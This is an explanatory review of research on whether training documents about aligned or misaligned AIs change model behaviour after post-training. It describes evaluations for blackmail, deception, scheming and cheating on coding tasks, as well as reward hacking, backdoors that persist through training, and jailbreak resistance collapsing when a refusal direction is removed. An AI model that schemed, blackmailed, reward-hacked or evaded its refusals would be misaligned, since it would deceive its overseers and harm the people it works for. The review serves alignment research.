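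On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, with the aligned version best and the misaligned version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the original models did, which left less room for differences.

The team then ran seven chat evaluations, which tested for behaviours such as blackmail, removal of safety checks, and deception in conversations drawn from ChatGPT. The aligned and misaligned versions scored about the same on five. The aligned version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being in hard cases. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. If models simply imitated the AIs described in their training documents,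 the misaligned documents should have made behaviour worse. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject of alignment more salient to the model.

The agent evaluations tested for scheming (covert rule-breaking) and for cheating on coding tasks that could not be passed legitimately. The aligned version did best on two of the scheming tests and worst on another, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly. Except on blackmail, chat evaluation scores generally rose during reinforcement learning, regardless of which documents the model had been trained on.

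OpenAI concludes that the documents' effects tend to disappear during reasoning post-training. But finding no difference between the finished models doesn't show that post-training erased one, because the documents may never have affected chat and agent behaviour.

### What could explain the disagreement

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | Similar to o4-mini, exact size unpublished |
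| When documents were added | Throughout, in midtraining or at the very end | After standard pretraining |
| Amount | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens, mixed with other text | About 0.34 billion tokens, unmixed |
| Type | AIs facing situations like those in the test | Part of the same collection |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | SFT and RLVR, without safety data |
| Evaluation | Two-option scenarios and personality questions | The same scenarios, plus chat and agent tests, with reasoning before each answer |

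The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found the expected differences on the questions they shared, but only OpenAI tested realistic chats and agents, so differences in evaluation may explain most of the disagreement. The original study had roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for every article question, so its models could have learned how AIs act in that kind of scenario without acquiring a broader disposition.

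Timing could also matter, and the study by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (August 2026) gives the cleanest comparison. They wrote a list of values and had a language model comment on about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents from the viewpoint of an assistant who holds them. They trained one model with 3 billion weights on the comments throughout pretraining and another only during midtraining. They matched the tokens that contributed to the loss and gave both models the same SFT. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model that had the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often. The difference was only about 4 points for a smaller model with less pretraining.

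The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT responses expressed the same persona as the comments. A disposition from pretraining may therefore show only after suitable post-training. Timing alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because documents added in the final billion tokens still made a difference of almost 20 points in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

The amount of earlier training may matter more. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took a one-billion-weight model trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained one copy on a final 500 million tokens of safety text and another on the same amount of web text. After identical SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on general preference data then lowered refusals by 24.0 points in the safety copy and 32.2 points in the web copy. Reinforcement learning on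 a simple arithmetic task produced a similar gap between the copies.

When Lu and colleagues started from a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same window had almost no effect. If the model OpenAI used had been trained on 6 trillion tokens, about as many as Olmo 3, 340 million tokens would be only 0.006 per cent of the total, compared with about 0.09 per cent for the smallest dose in the original study.

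Lu and colleagues also found that the safety text had to come last to protect refusals, which seems to contradict the case for early exposure. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues likewise found that midtraining was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. The explanation may be that refusals depend more on recent text and choices in moral dilemmas more on early text, but nobody has tested both in one large-scale experiment.

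The type of document may also matter. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in which documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for the model, improved behaviour on new agent evaluations. Those effects could persist through reinforcement learning. Models may generalize further from documents that explain principles than from stories about particular choices.

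Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning weakens the influence of midtraining more than SFT does. Baines and colleagues gave a model documents about dispatchers who follow a charter when they assign crews to ships' trading runs, then trained it on cases where following the charter and choosing the lowest price lead to the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the documents raised charter-following by 34 per cent after SFT, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the model's existing lead in charter-following shrank slightly.

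To separate these explanations, researchers would need one base model capable enough to act as an agent. They would add the same aligned, misaligned or neutral documents either throughout pretraining or only at the end, with equal numbers of tokens. They would then train each version with SFT and DPO in one branch and SFT and RLVR in another, and test it on the same scenarios, chats and agent tasks after every stage. Each condition would need several runs.

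If differences in chat appeared after SFT and vanished only during RLVR, reinforcement learning would be responsible for the loss. If they never appeared, what the model learned from the documents would have failed to generalize to chat. A cheaper first step would be to apply reasoning post-training to the models that Tice and colleagues released, though those models are too weak for realistic agent tests.

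### How little contrary training it takes

A disposition may survive because nothing in post-training conflicts with it. In their main experiment, Baines and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, 190 million tokens of midtraining that included the charter documents. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 cases where the charter and the lowest price gave the same answer. When the two conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning cases with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13 per cent. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to prefer the lowest price chose it 46 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent.

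The result is less surprising if one counts only the examples that distinguish the two motives. An example where both motives give the same answer provides no reason to prefer either. Only 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data distinguished them, but all of those examples favoured the same motive. The ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens is therefore a poor guide to which disposition the model will end up with. The setting is artificial, and most conditions had a single run, but the same sensitivity appeared in three models and with different amounts of midtraining.

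This may also explain why the differences in the first study lasted. Its post-training contained few examples about deception or power-seeking, and its further fine-tuning consisted of quizzes and code. *Beyond Safe Data* notes that backdoors, hidden behaviours that researchers train a model to show in response to a trigger, have persisted through SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Ordinary post-training data would rarely include the trigger, so training on it would do little to change the behaviour.

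### Behaviour and geometry

Neither of the two main studies measured activations, so neither shows whether representations persisted. Post-training could remove a difference in behaviour by changing only how representations affect the output. Two models could also have the same directions for honest and deceptive AIs but behave differently because one connects the assistant to the honest direction and the other to the deceptive one.

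Several results show that a single behavioural test can fail to detect what a model has retained. After the 164 contrary examples, the charter model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in chat about as often as before. After reinforcement learning, the model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), synthetic documents taught a model that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with being aligned. The model defended this belief in debate, but reward hacking still made it broadly misaligned.

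Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the activations of their finished models. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every version, but the models trained on the comments from the start still did better on values. Those values evidently don't depend on the refusal direction alone. The experiment doesn't show which other representations they depend on, or whether post-training changed those representations.

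The models from Tice and colleagues would suit a direct test because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Researchers could test directions for aligned and misaligned conduct in these models, as Du and colleagues tested the truth direction.

### Suppressed facts and missing facts

Developers who don't want a model to know something, such as how to make a weapon, can keep it out of the pretraining data or try to remove it later through further training, called unlearning. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that post-training often suppresses unwanted knowledge and behaviour without robustly removing them. If the weights still hold the facts, brief retraining may bring them back.

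Filtering should hold up better against this kind of recovery, because the model never learned the facts and whoever retrains it would have to supply them. Tice and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by O'Brien and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues, as showing that rigorous filtering can leave a model "deeply ignorant" of chosen technical topics.

An experiment by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues illustrates the difference with harmless material. They removed every SFT example that cited a particular article in their list of values. The model whose pretraining data discussed the article still cited it in suitable conversations, at 21 per cent of its usual rate on average over five articles, while the model with ordinary pretraining never did. This is a milder test than unlearning, because the SFT data omitted the articles but did not train the model to avoid them.

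Tice and colleagues designed their keyword filter to miss as little discussion of AI as possible, even though this meant also removing some unrelated text. They think such a filter is probably unsuitable for production models. A filtered model can still use a missing fact if a user puts it in the prompt or a developer adds it in fine-tuning.

Filtering is also less suited to dispositions than to facts. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, while adding aligned documents to unfiltered text lowered them to 9 per cent. A model that has read nothing about deceptive AIs can still learn about deception from text about people. Filtering also leaves it with fewer examples of well-behaved AIs.
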